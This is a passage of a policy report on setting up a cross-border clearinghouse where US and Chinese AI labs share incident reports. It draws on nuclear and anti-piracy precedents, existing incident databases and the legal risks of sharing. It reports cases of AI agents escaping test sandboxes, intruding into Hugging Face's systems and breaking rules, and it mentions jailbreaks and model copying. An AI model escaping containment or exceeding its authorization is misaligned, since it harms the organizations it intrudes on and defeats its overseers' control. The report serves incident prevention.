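WANO began with regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo and a coordinating office in London. Each centre answers to a regional board for the quality of its work and to the London office for following common policies. According to WANO, members can choose a centre for its location or its expertise. Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* records that the plant belonged to the Moscow centre from 1989 but later moved to Paris. A company that disagrees with its centre can therefore switch to another and stay in the association. A clearinghouse could also have an office in each country, although Beijing would be very unlikely to let a Chinese lab switch to the American one.

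Operators send WANO accounts of what has gone wrong at their plants, and a team with members from all four centres looks for lessons. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes two kinds of report that can result. A Significant Event Report analyses a serious event in depth, and members decide which lessons apply to them. A Significant Operating Experience Report makes recommendations that members are expected to carry out.

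WANO peer-reviews each member every four years. A visiting team compares the plant with WANO's standards and judges how well it has followed the recommendations. A clearinghouse that only sent notices and counted replies could not tell whether a lab had fixed anything.

Since the Fukushima accident of 2011, WANO has also sent chief executives prompt factual reports on events in the news. These reports cover each event's cause and importance, so that executives can judge whether it matters for their own plants and answer questions at home (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018).

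### Secret from the public but not from each other

WANO shares event reports with its members on a restricted website and does not publish its reviewers' findings. In World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, a WANO representative argues that reviewers can be "far more aggressive and forthright" because their criticism stays private. The IAEA, by contrast, has to publish its review teams' findings.

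The association is much less secretive among its own members. Chief executives openly compare their companies' performance at general meetings, which puts pressure on those that lag behind. A clearinghouse that hid the sender's name from other labs would lose this pressure, which matters because a voluntary body has few other ways to make its members improve.

It is hard to tell how much safer WANO has made nuclear power. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer worldwide in the 1990s, but regulators also tightened their rules and companies modernized their plants. Every commercial operator belongs to WANO, so there are no non-members to compare with. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* ranks WANO as the most significant international cooperation on nuclear safety, but this is the industry's judgement of itself, and outsiders cannot read WANO's reports to check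 it.

Fukushima is the main evidence against WANO. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, was a member when a tsunami led to three meltdowns there. The company's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of about that height was possible, but managers did not act in time. Seven months after the disaster, WANO's members met in Shenzhen and voted unanimously for reforms (WANO, 2015), which included changes to peer reviews and measures to improve WANO's credibility. WANO has probably helped plants avoid repeating one another's ordinary failures, but it could not make a company pay for protection against a danger its managers were reluctant to accept.

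The association has coped well with political rivalry. At the Shenzhen meeting, a Russian succeeded He Yu, of the Chinese state nuclear company CGN, as WANO's president. In August 2019 the United States put CGN on the Entity List, the same list that led FIRST to suspend Huawei a month later. WANO was then preparing to open an office in Shanghai, which WANO (2019) described as one of the biggest changes to its structure since its founding. The office opened in November 2021 (WANO, 2021). Being based in London may have made this easier for WANO than it would have been for an American corporation such as FIRST.

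### A piracy centre with both powers in it

Governments adopted the Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy and Armed Robbery against Ships in Asia (ReCAAP) in Tokyo in November 2004. It took effect in 2006 with 14 parties, including China, and created an Information Sharing Centre (ISC) in Singapore. The United States joined in September 2014 as the twentieth party, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Joins ReCAAP Anti-Piracy Council* (2014). Any existing party could have blocked the United States by objecting in writing within 90 days, so China evidently chose not to. ReCAAP ISC's twentieth-anniversary website, from 2026, lists both countries among ReCAAP's 21 parties and includes congratulations from a Chinese foreign ministry official and from the US Coast Guard officer who represents the United States on the governing council.

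The *Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy and Armed Robbery against Ships* (Centre for International Law, 2004) makes its information-sharing centre an international organization. An agreement with Singapore, the host state, gives the centre and its staff the immunities they need for their work. Each party to the treaty has one seat on the centre's council, which decides by consensus and chooses the executive director. The present director spent 37 years in the Indian Coast Guard, and member governments have seconded officers to the staff.

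The treaty also states that nothing done under it affects any party's position in a territorial dispute. China and several of its neighbours could therefore exchange reports about robberies in the South China Sea without conceding any territorial claims there. A similar clause in an AI agreement could establish that sending a report does not admit legal liability or change either government's position on export controls.

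The United States and China contribute little money to the anti-piracy centre. Singapore, the host, supplied about S$2.17 million (75%) of the S$2.88 million that members gave for the 2025 financial year (ReCAAP ISC, 2025). China gave US$50,000, about 2% of the total, and the list shows no American payment. At roughly US$2.2 million a year, such a centre is cheap by the standards of AI companies. But because the host provides most of the money, other members may question the centre's independence.

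### How a robbery becomes an alert

Each country names a focal point, usually its coast guard, navy or maritime authority. When thieves board a ship, the crew or the shipping company tells the authorities, and the focal point checks the details before reporting to the centre. Staff then grade the incident from category 1, which covers hijackings and kidnappings, to category 4, in which the intruders are unarmed and nobody is hurt. The centre may not release a country's information without that country's consent. If the centre warns of an imminent attack, governments must promptly pass the warning on to ships in the area.

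Governments now supply almost all the information, through focal points and a contact point in Hong Kong that together sent 42% of the reports in 2007 and 98% in 2025. Checking takes time, and over those nineteen years only 35% of reports arrived within a day, while 40% took more than five days. The share that arrived within a day rose to 67% in 2025, but Singapore's focal point sent 83 of the 88 reports that arrived that quickly. If a clearinghouse relied on national nodes, one prompt node could likewise make the overall figures look good even though the others were slow.

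| Period | Reported incidents in Asia |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 100 |
| 2010 | 167 |
| 2015 | 203 |
| 2018 | 76 |
| 2021 | 82 |
| 2024 | 107 |
| 2025 | 132 |
| January–June 2026 | 35 |

These figures do not show that sharing information reduces piracy. EIAS's 2013 paper *Countering Maritime Piracy and Robbery in Southeast Asia* credits ReCAAP with much of the fall in attacks since their peak in 2000. But a large part of that fall came before the centre opened, and incidents rose again to 203 in 2015. Some increases may also reflect better reporting.

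The most recent fall has a clearer cause. Incidents dropped from 96 in the first half of 2025 to 35 in the first half of 2026, after Indonesian authorities arrested suspects in July 2025 (ReCAAP ISC, 2026). The centre believes that better information sharing helped lead to arrests, which is plausible. But it could not have arrested anyone itself, just as a clearinghouse could not make a lab repair its test environments.

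Even so, the centre has earned a good reputation. In *Maritime security in Southeast Asia*, Bueger calls ReCAAP one of the few legally binding and well-established arrangements of its kind, and notes that it became a model for similar ones in the western Indian Ocean and the Gulf of Guinea.

### Why Indonesia and Malaysia stayed outside

Indonesia, whose police did much to reduce the robberies, has never joined ReCAAP, and neither has Malaysia, although the treaty names both among the sixteen countries that could sign from the start. Both lie along the Straits of Malacca and Singapore, where 82% of the incidents in 2025 took place. All 21 incidents that the centre recorded there in the first half of 2026 happened close to Indonesian islands.

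Neither government has fully explained its absence. In The Borneo Post's *call on M'sia to join regional maritime movement against piracy* (2015), a Malaysian shipping association blamed disagreement over putting the headquarters in Singapore. It said Malaysia's transport ministry had agreed to join but the foreign ministry had refused for undisclosed reasons. Malaysia already hosted a piracy reporting centre in Kuala Lumpur, run by a private body, the International Maritime Bureau. Scholars who have studied Indonesia's refusal emphasize the country's sensitivity about sovereignty in the straits. *Multilateral cooperation against maritime piracy in the Straits of Malacca* (2023) adds that neither country regards piracy as a security priority. The foreign companies whose ships pass through the straits have more to lose from piracy than either country does.

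Officials from both countries nonetheless attend the centre's workshops, and the director visited their maritime agencies in 2025. These contacts are useful, but they don't give the centre a right to receive reports. If Washington or Beijing objected to a clearinghouse's location, the clearinghouse could likewise be on friendly terms with the labs that had the most to report but have no right to their information.

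### Common enemies and competing labs

| | WANO | ReCAAP's centre | AI clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that run nuclear plants | Government focal points | Labs, perhaps through national nodes |
| Who reads | Other operators | Member governments, and shipping companies through public reports and alerts | Safety and security staff at labs |
| What is secret | Event reports and reviews, from outsiders | Anything a government has not agreed to release | The sender's name, even from other members |
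| Why members join | An accident anywhere threatens every operator | Robbers threaten every country's ships | A rival's accident may bring stricter rules for all, but it may also bring new customers |

Nuclear operators rarely compete for the same customers. A plant in Guangdong cannot sell electricity in Ohio, so its owner gains nothing when an American plant closes. Companies that build reactors do compete for orders abroad, and some belong to the same corporate groups as operators, but knowing how another plant's pump failed seldom helps anyone win a contract. AI labs, by contrast, can sell to the same customers almost anywhere their governments allow.

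This rivalry reduces a lab's incentive to share warnings. Suppose a lab loses *c* by sending a warning, which reduces the chance of a serious accident by *q* at each of *n* other labs. If the sender would lose *h* from such an accident through lower public trust and stricter regulation, sharing is worthwhile when *nqh* is greater than *c*. But if the sender would also gain *g* by taking customers from the lab that had the accident, sharing is worthwhile only when *nq*(*h* − *g*) is greater than *c*.

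With eleven other labs, a *q* of 0.1% and an *h* of $10 billion, the warning is worth $110 million to its sender. If *g* is $6 billion, the value falls to $44 million, and a lab that expects to lose $60 million by sharing will keep quiet. These numbers are invented, but in the formula de-identification reduces only *c*. If *g* is greater than *h*, the lab has no selfish reason to warn its rivals, even through a perfectly anonymous system.

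Labs suffer to some extent from one another's accidents, as the American bill that followed OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 suggests. But an accident in San Francisco might lead Congress to restrict American labs and leave Chinese ones free to catch up, whereas Chernobyl turned voters against reactors in countries with no connection to the Soviet industry.

Piracy is also easier to report because the blame falls mainly on the robbers, although a focal point may be embarrassed about poor policing in its own waters. A lab that reports an escaped agent is accusing itself. The nearest AI equivalent to pirates would be criminals who misuse models from several companies or try to steal them. Reports about them would be a sensible place to start, because every lab would want them caught and none would have to begin by admitting a mistake. These reports would have to exclude attacks by state-backed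 hackers, as Elmgren and Koh proposed for the direct channel.

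## Which AI incident databases and industry arrangements could it grow from?

Several public databases record AI accidents, and companies and governments have set up closer exchanges since 2025. The databases are open to people in both countries but contain little about what goes wrong inside labs. The closer exchanges mostly serve one country, and some treat companies in the other as a threat.

### Three collections of AI incidents

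The AI Incident Database opened in 2020, and an American non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a report of harm, usually a news article. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing entry, and give each new incident a number. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States but not China, runs a larger and more automated system called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans the news, groups articles about the same event and labels the kind of harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, plots the monitor's records from January 2020 to August 2026 and finds an overall rise. The report sensibly labels the records as media reports, since the rise could reflect more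 accidents, more use of AI or more news coverage.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched something closer to a clearinghouse, called AI Incident Sharing, in October 2024. An organization can report attacks on its AI systems or failures in them, and MITRE removes identifying details before passing the report to other participants. More than fifteen organizations helped to set the scheme up, but MITRE does not appear to have published how many reports it receives. A Chinese lab would also hesitate to share incidents with MITRE because it is a contractor to the American military.

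The OECD also published a common form for incident reports in February 2025. It has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. The OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* reports that two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, are considering building on the form. It also warns that security teams may not adopt the form because it collects too little of the information they need. The article separates accidents from attacks, and its example of an accident is a British traffic camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 fits neither group well, because systems were attacked but no person had ordered the attack.

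### Why near misses stay out

A database that relied on the press would have first recorded that intrusion on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced it. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the makeshift message board in late May, about seven weeks earlier. The database would probably have missed Anthropic's three break-ins if the company had not found them in its own records and published them.

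Suppose labs have 100 near misses for every harmful incident, and journalists learn of half the harmful incidents but only one near miss in 200. The database would then contain equal numbers of each, and a reader would conclude that near misses were about as common as harmful incidents. These figures are invented, but the database does underrepresent near misses, and collecting more news would not correct this. The near misses that do appear are also unusual, because a company chose to publish them or an employee talked.

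Chinese cases are probably even scarcer, because the OECD's monitor has relied mainly on English-language news. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Hangzhou, the monitor would likely record it only if an English-language outlet covered it.

Governments have done little to fill the gap. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Only six had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Seven had them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

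### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, and all six of its current members took part in the pilot. The Forum limits the exchange to three categories.

| Category | Examples | Closest clearinghouse message |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Safety finding |
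| Threats | Signs that someone is trying to get into a model or tamper with it, and who it might be | Incident report |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical or biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, model autonomy | Capability warning |

Near misses have no category of their own, although the Forum recommends sharing them voluntarily. A lab whose agent escaped from a test could report the escape under model autonomy, but the report would then be about what the model can do. Other labs would also want to know how the test environment failed.

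The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies and helped it develop resources against misuse, but it gives no examples and no count of messages. The events of July 2026 are better evidence, and they reflect poorly on the pilot. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to it, yet Anthropic started searching its records only after OpenAI had told the public. If any earlier warning went through the Forum, it did not prompt that search.

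The legal and technical arrangements behind the exchange may be the most useful thing the Forum has built. They protect trade secrets and keep the companies within competition law. The members took time to agree on them, and a clearinghouse could reuse much of the work. The Forum also wants to admit other frontier companies and explore sharing with governments. It presented its approach at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST in May 2026.

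### The dispute over copied models

Any Chinese lab considering applying would have to weigh Bloomberg's report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese companies that copied their models. The Forum's account of its work, from May, does not mention copying. But its "threats" category covers unauthorized access to models, which could easily include fake accounts opened to collect a model's answers, and members may use what they receive to build profiles of threat actors. The account is therefore consistent with Bloomberg's report but does not confirm it.

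The underlying accusation came from Anthropic, which said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. All three companies are among the ten in China that might one day send reports to a clearinghouse.

The labs suspected of copying are potential members, unlike the criminals whom every lab wants to catch. If DeepSeek joined the Forum, the American companies would either stop sending messages about copying or move them to a channel DeepSeek could not read, and DeepSeek would have to assume they had. It would also wonder whether a report about its own failed safeguards might be added to a file about its conduct.

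The Forum would therefore work better as an American node than as a joint body. It could keep handling complaints about copying among its present members and send abroad only the safety lessons those members agree to release. Separate staff would have to handle the clearinghouse and the copying cases. The clearinghouse's rules could exclude disputes over copying, much as the Asian piracy agreement leaves territorial claims alone.

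This would let both sides discuss badly sealed test environments without first settling who copied whom, but it would not remove the suspicion. A Chinese lab would have only the Forum's word that the two groups of staff were separate, and American companies would still dislike helping a firm they accuse of theft.

### Washington's unfinished exchange

American security experts strongly support more sharing. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among ways to improve AI security, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. They ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by foreign states first in importance. The official American schemes reflect similar priorities.

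The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis center for AI, or AI-ISAC. ISACs let firms in one industry exchange security warnings, and banks and power companies have had them for years. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that officials were in an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date. The center does not appear to have launched by early December.

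The government set up a related body. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the National Security Agency and other departments. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that it resembles the planned AI-ISAC. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a group of AI developers, including makers of open-source models, and companies that run essential services.

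This body deals with flaws that AI models find in other people's software, so that companies don't duplicate each other's searches and the most urgent repairs come first. A bank might learn from it about a hole in its payment system, but the body has no evident role in telling one lab how another lab's agents escaped. Despite its name, it does a different job from the clearinghouse that American and Chinese labs would need.

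A third effort concerns the labs' own failures. The White House task force on "super intelligence" adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the system Emil Michael is designing should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force. CISA has more experience of this work. In January 2025 it published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents with companies, agencies and international partners (CISA, 2025). But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that the agency had been missing from public discussion of the new group.

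The task force may help labs learn more about themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. An auditor might recognize a near miss that managers had mistaken for a broken server. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits.

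None of these bodies is likely to admit a Chinese company. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls for an AI-ISAC in which frontier developers and national security agencies exchange threat intelligence. It opens with an imagined attack in 2028 in which Chinese spies poison an American coding model. Such an AI-ISAC could still receive general lessons from abroad, but it would be a poor place for a Chinese lab to report its own mistakes.

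### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The newest industry proposal, which has no such political purpose, is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that supports open-source software, published a draft plan for it on 4 August 2026. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits the draft to participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations. Contributors included Nvidia, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish tests, detection rules and safer configurations. The draft recommends that no single company or part of the industry control SAFE's findings.

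According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an AI system that:

- enters or exploits another organization's system without permission;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authority to do so.

They would also have to report some near misses and keep the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions and the credentials it used. The duty to report would apply even if the agent had mistaken the target for a simulation. These rules would have required reports about both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

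The draft also sets time limits, which Cybersecurity Dive and Axios describe. The last column shows when each limit would have expired if OpenAI had been a member, counting from Monday 20 July, when it recognized that its own agents were the intruder.

| Time limit | What the member does | Deadline in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations | 20 July |
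| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data | 23 July |
| Four business days | Send a first confidential report to SAFE | 24 July |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 19 August |
| 90 days | Report on repairs | 18 October |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day, so the deadline for the confidential report would have come three days after the news. The early July outage is a harder test because the agents had taken over a server that belonged to OpenAI. The outage would have been reportable only if it counted as one of the near misses that the draft covers, yet a warning at that stage could have helped other labs the most.

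SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's reporting system for pilots, and an Nvidia executive compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. The designers have not copied the waiver of penalties that gives pilots a reason to report. SAFE has no formal safe harbour, or legal protection for companies that report, and its designers would often want the company to publish its own account within a month. Another Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the incidents that prompted the plan, are not members of the alliance.

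Chinese companies could find SAFE easier to approach than the other American schemes. Huawei and Tencent have been members of the Linux Foundation for years, and anyone can comment on SAFE's draft. Under the draft, governments would be invited only as observers. But the Foundation is subject to American sanctions law, which is why the maintainers of the Linux kernel, its best-known project, removed a group of Russian developers in October 2024. SAFE could face the same problem FIRST had with Huawei.

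Another recent arrangement has the support of leading labs but little procedure. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta, two of the six companies in the Forum's pilot, did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, so an alert could circulate among the signers without any government office in Washington or Beijing receiving it.

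### China's plans, grades and commitments

China has more official arrangements for handling AI incidents than the United States, but less visible exchange between companies. In addition to the 2025 national emergency plan, China has an AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The framework called for tracking AI flaws and incidents and for a way for developers to report and share them. CNCERT/CC, the national cyber response team, led work on a second version a year later.

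China also grades cyber incidents by numerical thresholds, which are attached to reporting rules that took effect in November 2025. An incident belongs in the highest of the four grades if, for example, it leaks personal data on more than 100 million people or causes direct losses above 100 million yuan. The third-highest grade starts at 1 million people or 5 million yuan. TC260 has applied a similar four-step scale to generative AI services in a guide to emergency response. Such thresholds help officials decide quickly whom to call, but because they measure damage, an agent's harmless escape from a test would get the lowest grade, if it counted at all.

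China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a database for flaws in AI products. It is part of the same platform that Alibaba Cloud was suspended from after the Log4j incident. Foreign labs would have doubts about sending anything there.

The closest Chinese counterpart to the Frontier Model Forum is probably the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. In December 2024 it persuaded 17 companies to sign commitments to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their work. The alliance works closely with a research institute under the same ministry, so it is less independent of the government than the Forum is. It does not appear to run a confidential exchange of warnings among labs, although one could exist without publicity.

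Independent testing is further along. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, opened a risk monitoring platform in November 2025. Its first report covered 50 models from 15 companies in China, the United States and Europe, and compared how much each could help with cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, and how likely people were to lose control of it. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, also wrote a framework for managing frontier risks. They published version 2.0 in July 2026, according to the World Internet Conference report. In 2025 the laboratory tested recent models against the first version, which has a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable danger. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one.

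These tests don't depend on a lab admitting anything, and they work the same way for American and Chinese models. A clearinghouse could use them to check some safety findings and capability warnings. But testers can examine only models they can access, so they, like newspapers, would miss an accident with an unreleased model.

### What could be joined across the border

Existing definitions of an AI incident are similar despite the political differences. The OECD defines one as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The World Internet Conference report's definition lists nearly the same harms. The report also recommends building on the OECD's common reporting form, and cites the Frontier Model Forum on how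 to connect incident reporting with emergency response.

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, half of the ten Chinese companies that might use a clearinghouse, contributed to the report. A researcher at the University of Cambridge and one from Beijing led the project together. The report does not represent the positions of these institutions, and no American frontier developer contributed, but it is good evidence that Chinese experts would not reject this form because of its origin.

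Definitions differ on near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts them as "incidents", and found no consensus on that term as of July 2025. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have caused harm a "hazard". The escape of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 would therefore be an incident under the paper's definition and a hazard under the OECD's. A separate box for near misses on the reporting form would solve this without changing either definition.

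The same approach would work for severity. If the form asked for the number of people affected, the financial loss and the hours of disruption, Chinese officials could calculate their own grade and a lab abroad could ignore that grade. The form would also need fields, which the OECD version lacks, for how an attacker or an agent got in.

Software security already has a numbering system that both countries use. The CVE programme, which MITRE runs with American government money, has numbered publicly known flaws since 1999. The Log4j flaw, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. Companies including Huawei and Alibaba may assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, and China's national databases list CVE numbers beside their own. The programme nearly lost its American funding in April 2025, so the two sides should not rely on one government to number AI incidents. Confidential reports should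 also have random numbers, because a running count or a prefix for each country would help readers guess the sender.

| Part | Could both countries use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Yes | The wording already nearly matches |
| Reporting form | Yes, with changes | It needs fields for near misses and for how a break-in happened |
| Severity grades | Partly | Each country can keep its own if the form gives the underlying figures |
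| Incident numbers | Yes | Companies in both countries already use CVE numbers |
| Independent model tests | Partly | They cover released models, and some results would help attackers |
| Databases of unfixed flaws | No | Each side suspects the other's security agencies of using them |
| Intelligence about model copying | No | The subjects of the messages would be among the readers |
| Original logs | No | They identify the lab and contain trade secrets |

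The "yes" rows are easy to agree on because they cover only how to describe an incident and don't oblige labs to report any. A shared form would be of little use if labs didn't fill it in, but testing it on incidents that are already public would take little effort. The Forum and a Chinese institute such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which helped write the World Internet Conference report, could each fill in the form for the Hugging Face intrusion and nine other well-known incidents, then compare their answers. Neither would need to reveal secrets, and they would learn where they disagree about severity before an urgent report depended on it.

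## What legal risks would a lab take by sending a report?

Filling in a shared form about well-known incidents would break no law in either country. A confidential report about an unpublished failure is riskier because it would send technical information to competitors abroad and leave a dated record of what the lab knew. Neither country appears to have a law written for such reports, so a lab's lawyers would have to apply rules made for exports, cartels, hacking and espionage.

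### American export controls

American export rules cover information as well as goods. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending an item out of the country in any manner is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Spoken and written exchanges count as releases under *§ 734.15*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?*, a release counts as an export to the person's country of nationality. If a Chinese analyst at a clearinghouse in Geneva read an American lab's report, the lab would therefore have to check the rules for both China and Switzerland.

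US export rules apply only to certain information. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, a company has no duties if neither its item nor its activity falls within the regulations. "Technology" means roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product or a piece of software. Advice to check any service that test sandboxes share hardly qualifies, but a recipe for training a model to find unknown software flaws might. Even then, most technology not on the government's control list can go to China without a licence, unless other rules restrict the recipient or the use.

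The control list covers some technology for breaking into computers. Those entries exempt information exchanged to fix a flaw or respond to a cyber incident, provided it goes to those who carry out or coordinate the repair. A clearinghouse could probably rely on this exemption if it helped organize repairs, but it would have a weaker claim if it only passed lessons to rival labs. No court or official guidance appears to have settled the point.

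Published information is also exempt. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, information counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. A confidential notice to twelve labs doesn't meet that condition, so a lab could post a technical finding on its website without a licence but might need one to send the same finding privately to a lab in Beijing.

Model weights are no longer on the control list. The government never enforced the January 2025 rule that added them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the change to 19 November. But the Bureau can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, and its parent, the Commerce Department,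 sent one to Anthropic in June.

The letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

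The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two new claims: that a model can itself be controlled technology, and that using a model remotely counts as an export. The Bureau took the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a bill before Congress would grant the power that the letter relied on. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued, but the controls ended within days, so a court may never rule on these claims.

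The letter restricted access to models and did not mention safety reports. But if a model is controlled technology, a detailed account of how it works might be too. A safety report can also lead to restrictions like these, since the letter followed a tip from another American company about Fable's safeguards.

### Companies on the Entity List

The rules are stricter when the recipient is on the Entity List. American companies may not send listed firms goods, software or technology without a licence (齐, 2026, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*). For most of those firms, the restriction covers even technology that is not on the control list. Huawei and Zhipu, two of the ten Chinese companies that might join a clearinghouse, are on the Entity List. Huawei lost its place in FIRST because of its listing, and the United States added Zhipu in January 2025.

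DeepSeek could also be blacklisted. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of American agencies approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A clearinghouse that sends every notice to every member, including DeepSeek, would have to stop or get a licence as soon as the administration listed the company.

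### Competition law

American antitrust law allows competitors to exchange information but forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab would take little risk by sending a notice about a badly sealed test environment, but more by sending a capability warning that reveals when it plans to release its next model, because companies can use each other's plans to avoid competing.

The greatest legal risk would come from what labs did after reading a warning. If twelve labs agreed to postpone similar models, a court could treat this as an agreement to limit supply, even if their only motive was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. A clearinghouse should therefore pass on facts and leave each lab to decide alone how to respond.

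The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so labs have less official advice about anything outside cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's legal arrangements have so far covered only American companies. Before joining a wider scheme, labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

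### The sharing law that expires on 11 December

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest thing to an American safe harbour. It is in force as of early December 2026 but will expire on the 11th unless Congress acts again.

The Act first lapsed on 30 September 2025. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) lists the protections companies lost, including those against liability and antitrust claims and those limiting how regulators could use the information companies shared. A spending law renewed the Act retroactively for a year in February 2026, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A September bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

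*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the delay is due to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

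Even if Congress made the Act permanent, it would protect only some reports. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes the Act as covering cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, meaning signs of an attack and ways to stop one. The Act would probably cover a list of credentials that an agent stole, but not a finding that models break rules when a task is impossible. It clearly would not cover a warning that a model can help with biological weapons.

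The legal risk also depends on who receives the report. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that companies may share with the government and with each other. The Act's definitions exclude "foreign powers", which include foreign governments and bodies they control. The Act might therefore protect sharing with a private foundation in Switzerland, but it would not protect sharing with a Chinese government node. It is unclear whether it would protect sharing with a clearinghouse run by several governments under a treaty.

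The Act permits this sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a lawyer might make the risky argument that it overrides export controls. The Commerce Department would probably disagree, and few labs would want to be the first to test the argument.

### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

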